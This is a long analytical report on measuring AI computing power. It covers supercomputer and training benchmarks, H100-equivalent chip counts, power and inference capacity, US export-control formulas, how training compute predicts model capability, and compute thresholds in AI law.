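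CHIE-4 shows how much the choice of benchmark matters for a machine built from recent AI chips, in this case Nvidia's B200. It ranked only 21st on the June list. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on LINPACK but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP, based on CHIE-4's score in TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1* (2025).

HPL-MxP fixes LINPACK's worst fault as a test of AI hardware, which is that it requires 64-bit arithmetic. But entry is still voluntary, and operators can still choose a matrix large enough to hide the effect of a slow network. The test matrix also has large numbers on its diagonal, so the program can skip LINPACK's row swaps. LineShine scored 72% of its 16-bit peak, far above the share reached in any published training run on a large cluster. Entrants also choose their own number formats, so one machine's score may come from 16-bit arithmetic and another's from 8-bit.

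HPCG shows which machines have fast memory, but it is a poor guide to training, which does hundreds of operations per byte. Fugaku, ninth on LINPACK in June, was third on HPCG. CHIE-4 narrowly beat Switzerland's Alps on HPCG, although Alps is more than three times as fast on LINPACK. Text generation is the AI task most like HPCG. It also leaves the processors waiting for data, but it reads memory more regularly and uses numbers with far fewer bits.

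### Timing a real training job

MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, times the training of actual models. Each test fixes a model, a dataset and a target quality, and the score is the number of minutes the system needs to reach that target. Unlike a count of operations, this score reflects how much the model learns from each operation. An entrant who uses very low precision or an enormous batch may do more operations per second, but if the model learns less from each one, the system needs more of them to reach the target, and the score includes the time they take.

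The largest language-model test trains Llama 3.1 405B, starting from saved parameters instead of random ones. In the June 2025 round, the fastest system took 27.3 minutes with 2,496 Blackwell chips. In November 2025, Nvidia took 18.8 minutes with 2,560 chips and 10 minutes with 5,120. Better software, including a switch to 4-bit arithmetic for much of the work, raised speed by about 45% with almost the same number of chips. Doubling the number of chips made training about 1.9 times as fast, which is evidence of how well the network performs that chip specifications can't provide.

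But even if all 5,120 chips had run at their full 4-bit peak for the whole ten minutes, they would have done less than a thousandth of the computation Meta needed to train the model. At the failure rate Meta recorded, a cluster of that size would be interrupted about every ten hours, so a ten-minute benchmark hardly tests recovery from failures.

MLPerf results also depend on who enters and how hard they try. Vendors' engineers tune for each test, so a customer with the same chips may not get the same speed. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm with a rival benchmark for running models, complains in *About InferenceX* that participants in static benchmarks often submit software built for the test. Small entries can still be useful for comparing chips, but nobody has entered a system close to the size of Colossus, so MLPerf can't rank the largest clusters.

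### Counting in H100-equivalents

If owners won't run a test, outsiders can count their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different kinds of chips by dividing each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. The B300's peak is 4,500 teraflop/s and the H100's is 1,979, so a B300 counts as 2.27 H100-equivalents and a cluster of 100,000 B300s counts as 227,000.

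Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the format is now common for running models and for training them at the major laboratories. It says the choice seldom matters, because a chip's speed usually doubles when the length of its numbers halves. That is true of the B300 between 16 and 8 bits, but not of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. The table shows how many H100s each chip is worth by different measures. It includes the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China.

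| Chip | 64-bit speed | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Each chip's fastest format | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| B300 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Rubin | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 6.6 |

A Rubin chip is therefore worth four H100s to a developer who trains in 16 bits and almost nine to one who trains in 8 bits. Using each chip's fastest format doubles the 8-bit figure, but it compares Rubin's 4-bit operations with the H100's 8-bit ones, and a 4-bit operation is worth less. As more Rubin chips enter service, a total in H100-equivalents will mean little without the number format used to calculate it.

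Chip companies rarely publish their sales, so the counts are estimates too. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI makes them. For Nvidia and AMD, the researchers split reported revenue among chip models and divide by estimated prices. For example, if AMD earned $1 billion from a chip that sold for $12,500, it sold 80,000 of them. For Amazon's Trainium2, they start from two large data centres that together have about 1.3 million of the chips, which they judge to be about half of the total. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the two sites have around 870,000 H100-equivalents.

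For Huawei, Epoch AI relied on outside analysts, who disagree. SemiAnalysis projected that the company would make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. Epoch AI mostly followed SemiAnalysis, whose figures were more detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The Commerce Department's figure would give about 160,000 at most. That figure may have covered only chips made entirely in China, but the interval still looks too narrow for sources that differ by a factor of four.

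### The stock of AI chips and its growth

Epoch AI's world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents dates from January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and is now well out of date. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped chips with the computing power of about 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It shipped about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

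The growth rate of the total stock is easy to confuse with the growth rate of quarterly additions. The total stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI says any further slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations. If the total stock grew over the past year at the 2.6-fold rate Epoch AI now gives for computing capacity, it would have reached about 36 million H100-equivalents by December 2026.

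Estimates of where AI chips end up are better than the TOP500 for comparing countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power in AI chips sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate combines customs records with Chinese production, so it could miss smuggled chips and understate China's share.

A country's total is still a poor measure of any one developer's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to work outside the frontier labs, and OpenAI's disclosed power capacity corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's totals also include chips that owners have bought but not yet installed, exclude smaller manufacturers' chips, and don't subtract retired ones.

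### Power and cost

A data centre's power capacity is harder to hide than its chips. Researchers estimate it from satellite images of cooling equipment, as they did for Huawei's Horinger site, and from building permits, which can list generators and electrical equipment. They then divide it by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips the site can support. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rated power. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.4 kilowatts, and a gigawatt supports around 710,000 of them.

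The same gigawatt would support about 360,000 B300s, each rated at 1,400 watts, or 810,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 640,000 per gigawatt. These three results are close enough for power to be a useful check on a chip count. Rubin is again the exception, because at 2.3 kilowatts per chip, the upper figure reported, a gigawatt gives about 880,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits but 1.9 million at 8 bits.

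Spending on chips is a worse measure of computing power. You et al. cite an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. A billion dollars would buy Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 165,000 H100s, or at most 50,000 actual H100s. Most of that gap is profit that Amazon doesn't have to pay to a chip supplier. Comparing two companies' computing power by their chip spending can therefore be wrong by a factor of three, even before accounting for how well the chips work.

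### Capacity for serving models

FLOP/s also leaves out much of what matters when a model generates answers for users, including memory bandwidth. The H20, for example, has about a seventh of the H100's 8-bit speed but more memory bandwidth, at 4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.35.

Suppose a model's parameters take up 40 gigabytes in 8-bit form and one chip is serving one user. To generate each token, the chip has to read all of the parameters, which takes 12 milliseconds on an H100 and 10 on an H20, even though the H20 has a lower peak arithmetic speed. Reading the user's prompt is different, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. A prompt of 10,000 tokens requires about 8×10^14 operations, which at peak speed would take 0.4 seconds on an H100 and 2.7 seconds on an H20.

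Serving many users at once also favours the H100. If the chips only had to read the model's parameters, the H100 would overtake the H20 at about 44 simultaneous requests. In practice, they also have to read stored results for every user's earlier text, which can make that number much higher. The H20 can therefore match an H100 for some inference (running a finished model) while being far worse for pretraining.

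AI agents increase this memory traffic. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, results from outside tools typically lengthen the model's input, each output is often only a few hundred tokens, and the same opening text is repeated every turn. A system can avoid reprocessing that opening by keeping the results of its earlier computation, but it needs enough memory to store them and enough bandwidth to read them.

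*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined this index with Epoch AI's chip-sales data and found that capacity for serving agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. On average, an H100-equivalent of hardware could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, an improvement that a count in H100-equivalents would miss.

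Uncertainty in the sales data carries over into Li's index, which rates hardware without timing every system that companies use. Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis both have benchmarks that time agent-like work on real systems. Artificial Analysis allows the shortcuts that companies use in production, such as reusing stored results, and checks that they don't reduce output quality. These benchmarks are better for choosing between two systems, but Li's index can cover the world's whole stock of chips.

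Inference capacity matters to developers as well as users, because generating text uses most of the chips in reinforcement learning runs like Beam's. A cluster with faster memory could be better for this work than one with a higher peak speed.

### Export-control formulas

Governments need a measure that they can write into law and calculate from a specification sheet. Since October 2023, US export rules have used total processing performance (TPP):

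TPP = peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format used. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. For an H100, 8-bit arithmetic gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 16-bit arithmetic gives almost the same. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from raising or lowering its score by quoting a different format. Exporters need a licence to send a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China, and lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

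A rule from October 2022 restricts exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. It defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflop/s of 64-bit speed, or 200 of 32-bit speed, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. The volume limit makes this a test of density, so a large system spread over a big site might not qualify.

The two formulas give very different results for the B300. Its 4-bit speed gives it a TPP of 54,000, which is 3.4 times the H100's and 11 times the licensing threshold, but its 64-bit speed is among the lowest of any chip on the market. About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflop/s at 64-bit precision, while it would take 80,000 B300s, a cluster with the AI capacity of about 180,000 H100s. The definition still covers much smaller B300 clusters because of its 32-bit alternative, a threshold of 200 petaflop/s that roughly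 2,700 B300s can reach.

By contrast, the processor in LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, has 90% of the H100's 64-bit peak, but its TPP works out to only about 3,900 in either 64-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Unless its 8-bit units are unexpectedly fast, the chip would fall below the 4,800 threshold.

TPP also doesn't measure memory, and Nvidia designed the H20 to take advantage of that. The chip's TPP is 2,368, just under another limit in the rules of 2,400, but its memory is faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made some faster chips eligible for case-by-case approval, with ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. The H200 is within both limits, but the B300 exceeds them.

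### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How fast can a machine run scientific simulations? | HPCG for sparse problems, LINPACK for dense ones | Few real programs closely resemble either |
| Which chips train a given model fastest? | MLPerf Training | Short, heavily tuned runs on a few thousand chips |
| How fast could a large cluster train a model? | 16-bit or 8-bit peak, multiplied by the utilisation of similar runs | Utilisation can be wrong by a factor of two or three |
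| How many users or agents can a system serve? | Timed inference benchmarks, or an index that includes memory | Results depend on the model, the software and the length of the text |
| How much AI computing power does a country have? | H100-equivalents from sales and customs data, checked against power | Uncertain chip counts, and sensitive to the number format |
| Does a chip need an export licence? | TPP, with a limit on memory bandwidth | Ignores software and the size of the cluster |

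## Which compute measures predict what a model can do?

Total training compute is the most studied predictor of a language model's abilities. It works very well for comparing models that one developer built in the same way, but much less well across companies and years. Even two models with the same training compute, company and period can score 35% and 65% on the same test.

### The Chinchilla formula

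Training compute has its clearest link with a model's loss. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would still have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

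DeepMind researchers tested the approach by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. It took nearly as much compute, yet the formula gives it a higher loss of 1.99. The loss therefore depends on how well the developer divides compute between parameters and training text, as well as on the total.

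Using ten times Chinchilla's compute, and increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, would lower the loss to 1.86 and reduce the part above E by about 30%.

The constants hold for one training method and one mix of text, and a developer who changes either needs a new fit. The formula also doesn't predict scores on particular tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models straight from pretraining with versions that had received further training, such as practice in following instructions. The pretrained models were close to the best scores that further training achieved on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, but far below the best scores on mathematics. Larger pretrained models also sometimes scored lower than smaller ones.

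### Training compute and test scores

Researchers can study the link between compute and test scores directly by collecting results for existing models. Ruan and colleagues did this in 2024 and called the results observational scaling laws. They used an S-shaped curve because scores can't go above 100%. On this curve, extra compute makes the most difference in the middle of the range.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) applied the same idea to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They adjusted each model's MMLU-Pro score for guessing and converted it into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score of p. They then estimated how log-odds changed with compute, controlling for the developer and three broad release periods.

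Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, enough to raise a score of 10% to about 20%, or 50% to 69%. Compute, developer and period together explained 53% of the variation between models, and compute alone explained 32%.

Even after allowing for the developer and the period, models differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. A 41-fold difference in compute corresponds to about 1.3 in log-odds, which is the gap between 35% and 65%. On a test of difficult mathematics, the spread was 186-fold.

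Mertens and colleagues nevertheless attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute. That figure is uncertain because it depends partly on a questionable compute estimate. They use a website's estimate of 4×10^27 FLOP for the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, their leading model at the end of the period. This is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, although Epoch expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train.

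If GPT-4.5 took 5×10^26 FLOP instead, compute would account for about 2.2 of the 2.5 points of log-odds between it and Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start. The slope, or the gain from ten times the compute, matters more. Among the larger models from major developers, it was only 0.47 points. With both changes, compute would explain roughly half of the improvement. But Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's estimates and still found compute to be the main factor at the frontier.

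Zhang and colleagues estimated how high a score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used scores from about 7,000 model versions on six tests, and for each test they drew a curve that 98% of models scored below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve was at 56% for MMLU-Pro and 54% for difficult mathematics.

They then fitted the curves to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. For four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, new models kept scoring above the old curve. Averaged over all six tests, the share below the curve differed from 98% by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Taking compute into account moderately improved predictions of the best attainable scores.

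### Combining many tests

Individual tests soon become too easy for the best models, which makes long-run comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is a number that controls how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because different models take overlapping sets of tests, the fit can compare two models that have no test in common. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Capabilities Index, on a different numerical scale.

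The fit doesn't use training compute as an input, so comparing the capability scores with compute is a fair test of whether compute matters. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because Meta had used the same training recipe within a family. Ten times the compute added 0.39 points on average. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

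The research organisation METR uses a more concrete measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times people on a set of software tasks, runs each model about eight times on every task, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

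*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared time horizons with training compute in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Most of its 30 data points were estimated from other tests instead of METR's own tasks. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and test, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation.

The line flattened for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss with a better balance of parameters and tokens. When they plotted that amount instead, the fit improved to 95%.

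The high percentages apply only within a model family. Giving each family its own starting level removes the differences between Meta's methods and those of Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Anyone comparing models from two companies would also have to predict those differences.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Newer models usually have more compute, better data, better designs and better training methods, so a graph of scores against compute also reflects the other improvements. Controlling for release date helps only partly, because companies use different methods at any one time, and those with the most compute may also have the best engineers and data.

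Many of the best models are also missing from graphs of accuracy against training compute because nobody has a compute estimate for them, as Denain (2025) notes in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. Compute estimates can also come partly from the scores themselves. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched for unfamiliar models that scored at least as well as models known to be above that level. This is a sensible way to compile a list, but using the results to show that compute predicts scores would be circular.

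Model families avoid much of this difficulty because the developer changes the amount of compute and keeps nearly everything else the same. They are the best evidence that compute itself improves models. But only a few developers have published such families, and the training runs in them are much smaller than the largest runs of 2026.

### Effective compute

Researchers often combine hardware and methods in one number. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that an older method would have needed for the same result:

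effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 2.51 on Ho and colleagues' scale, 0.91 more than GPT-4 scored two years earlier. At the average slope for the Llama families, gaining 0.91 from compute alone would take about 225 times as much training compute. Epoch AI says o3 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. By this estimate, o3's effective compute was about 225 times GPT-4's, and better methods contributed a factor of at least 75.

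That factor would be about 30 with the steepest of the three Llama slopes and about 650 with the shallowest. It also includes the benefit of letting o3 reason at length before answering, which uses no training compute. Effective compute can't independently predict capability, because researchers have to measure capability first in order to calculate it.

Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency improves. Anson Ho reviews the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, including a widely cited 2024 paper of his own that put the gain at threefold a year, not counting gains from post-training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) bases its estimate on the falling price of running open models at a fixed level of performance, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any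 model has needed to reach each of several capability levels.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | – |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | – |

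Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The MIRI estimate is about catching up with a level that others have already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Similarly, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, but 8,000-fold with small developers included. Small developers can learn from published methods and train on larger models' answers.

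Comparing models released close together can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks efficiency is likely improving several-fold a year, because different methods all point to rapid progress.

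### Gains that appear only at large scale

Multiplying compute by an efficiency gain assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including replacing the transformer with the design that came before it, made only about an eightfold difference.

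Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold at an easy target loss to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended the trend to the compute levels of 2023, where they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

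The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures rest on a very long extrapolation. Ho also thinks better training data, which the experiments didn't test, may explain much of the progress. His example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger model's outputs and kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute.

If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a developer with little compute can't make up for it by copying the leading companies' methods, because many of those methods give their full benefit only in large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough compute to use them.

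### What pretraining compute leaves out

Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. That changed with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth as much pretraining.

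Suppose a developer had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new techniques, $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training could give the same result. The developer would then gain far more by tripling the later-training budget than by enlarging the pretraining run.

This is probably why GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 2.16. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so the gains between them came from later training.

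GPT-4.5 was consistent with the older scaling trend. tmychow's newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much a tenfold increase in pretraining compute should have improved on GPT-4, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least that well. But by then another kind of training had become a more efficient way to improve models further.

Three other kinds of computation are easy to miss. Developers use existing models to write training text, and they train small models on larger models' answers (distillation). In both cases, the usual total for the new model leaves out the training of the model that wrote the text. The third is the computation a model uses while answering, which can change its score without changing the model.

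OpenAI's announcement of o1 in 2024 showed how much computation per answer can matter. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, using about 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, based on these results, that reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the effect of 100 times more computation per answer. He reasoned that the score rises half as steeply with reinforcement learning.

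The graphs had few points and no numbers on the compute axis, so the 10,000 figure is very rough. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues in 2025, an improved form of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, a common method. Those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's runs.

The computation a model needs per answer can also fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini generated 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach that score, at roughly a third of the cost. A test score is therefore a poor measure of efficiency unless the tester also reports the number of tokens used.

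By 2026, reinforcement learning had become a large part of some training runs. For Beam, a compute total that counted only pretraining would cover less than a third of the chips' time.

Training runs have also started growing again. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. A year later OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). That run gave OpenAI only a narrow overall lead. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives Astra a score of 166 on the Capabilities Index, the highest at the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, one of the most commercially important skills, Fable led by 167 to 164.

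### Compute for experiments

Even a full count of a model's training compute covers only a small part of the computing used to develop it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' research spending on computing with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Research spending on computing | Share for final training runs |
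|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs by dividing each model's training compute by a realistic speed per chip, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million, accounts for about 40% of the company's total.

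These figures are shares of spending. Final training runs probably make up a larger share of the operations, because chips often sit idle between experiments. Still, most of the money went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

A company's total research compute may therefore be a better guide to how fast its models will improve than the size of its latest run. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. In their forecasting model, experiments drive improvements in methods, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, AI models would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

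The agreement between the two trends is weak evidence for this model, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will appear closely related. The forecast also assumes that researchers, human or artificial, can't speed up progress without more computing power.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

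The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since smaller models keep outperforming older, larger ones. She thought a fixed threshold would therefore miss dangerous models and become outdated.

Later evidence supports much of her argument. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer in 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 with about 4×10^23 FLOP. With tenfold yearly gains, 10^22 FLOP would be enough. If McCandlish's remark about Anthropic's compute is right, most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, would fall below the compute threshold in the American state laws. Limits on training compute also don't cover the compute a model uses while answering.

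Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also writing in 2024, defended thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate a model's training compute with little effort before they build or test it. Regulators can then use tests and other evidence to decide which of the models above the threshold are risky. A high threshold also spares small developers, who cannot afford to train models that large. The EU law partly follows this approach, because a company can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing such risk.

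A filter of this kind works if models below the line are reliably less capable than the ones regulators worry about, even if compute doesn't predict each model's score. Zhang and colleagues' curves are the most relevant evidence, since they estimate the best scores that developers achieve with a given amount of compute. The curves stayed fairly stable for four tests but rose for mathematics, which suggests that a fixed line would let increasingly capable models through. The argument for a filter is sound if the goal is to find the new models trained with the most compute, but much weaker if the goal is to find every dangerous one. Regulators who keep a compute threshold would need to revise it regularly and add a second test based on capability.

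### How the measures compare

The table ranks the measures by how directly the evidence connects them to what models can do.

| Measure | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute within one model family | One slope explains 91% of the remaining variation in task length | Few families, none at the scale of the largest runs |
| Training compute across companies | With developer and period, explains 53% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores | A 41-fold spread in efficiency, and many guessed totals |
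| A company's research compute | Grew in step with OpenAI's time horizons | One company and two rising trends |
| Number of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | Indirect, as a limit on possible training and experiments | Most chips do other work |
| LINPACK speed | None in these studies | Leaves out time, low-precision speed and most AI clusters |

In 2023, when later training was a tiny part of total training compute, pretraining compute alone would have predicted what a model could do about as well as the total. For reasoning models, it is now clearly a worse predictor than the total.

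None of these studies tested whether LINPACK speed predicts a model's abilities, so they neither support nor disprove a connection. Any connection would probably depend on training compute, which differed 230-fold between the main models from Alps and Fugaku even though the machines have similar LINPACK speeds. A proper test would need many models whose developers had named the machine they used, but most leading models come from clusters with no LINPACK result.

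## What have forecasters got wrong by using supercomputer speed?

Forecasters who relied on supercomputer speed were often right about supercomputers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the fastest machine to reach 10^17 operations per second between 2015 and 2024, and Summit passed that speed in 2018. But he could not work out from speed alone how much computation training would take, or how much companies would spend on it. Most of the larger errors in such forecasts come from not knowing these two quantities.

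### Estimating the speed of a brain

Several forecasters asked when computers would be as fast as a human brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed by scaling up from the retina. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second.

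Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his lower estimate. For his upper estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10^17. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 2×10^16 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software. Their estimates of the computing power required ran from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10^43, for a model of individual molecules. A model of separate neurons and their signals would need 10^18.

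The table compares the predicted hardware dates with the outcomes. For supercomputers, the last column gives the year the top machine reached that speed on LINPACK.

| Forecast | Assumed brain speed (operations per second) | Hardware | Predicted | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A cheap computer | 2020s | About 2022, in 16-bit arithmetic |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower estimate | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
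| Bostrom, 1998, upper estimate | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | Fastest supercomputer | About 2010 | 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Fastest supercomputer | Early 2010s | 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 of hardware | About 2020 | Not yet |
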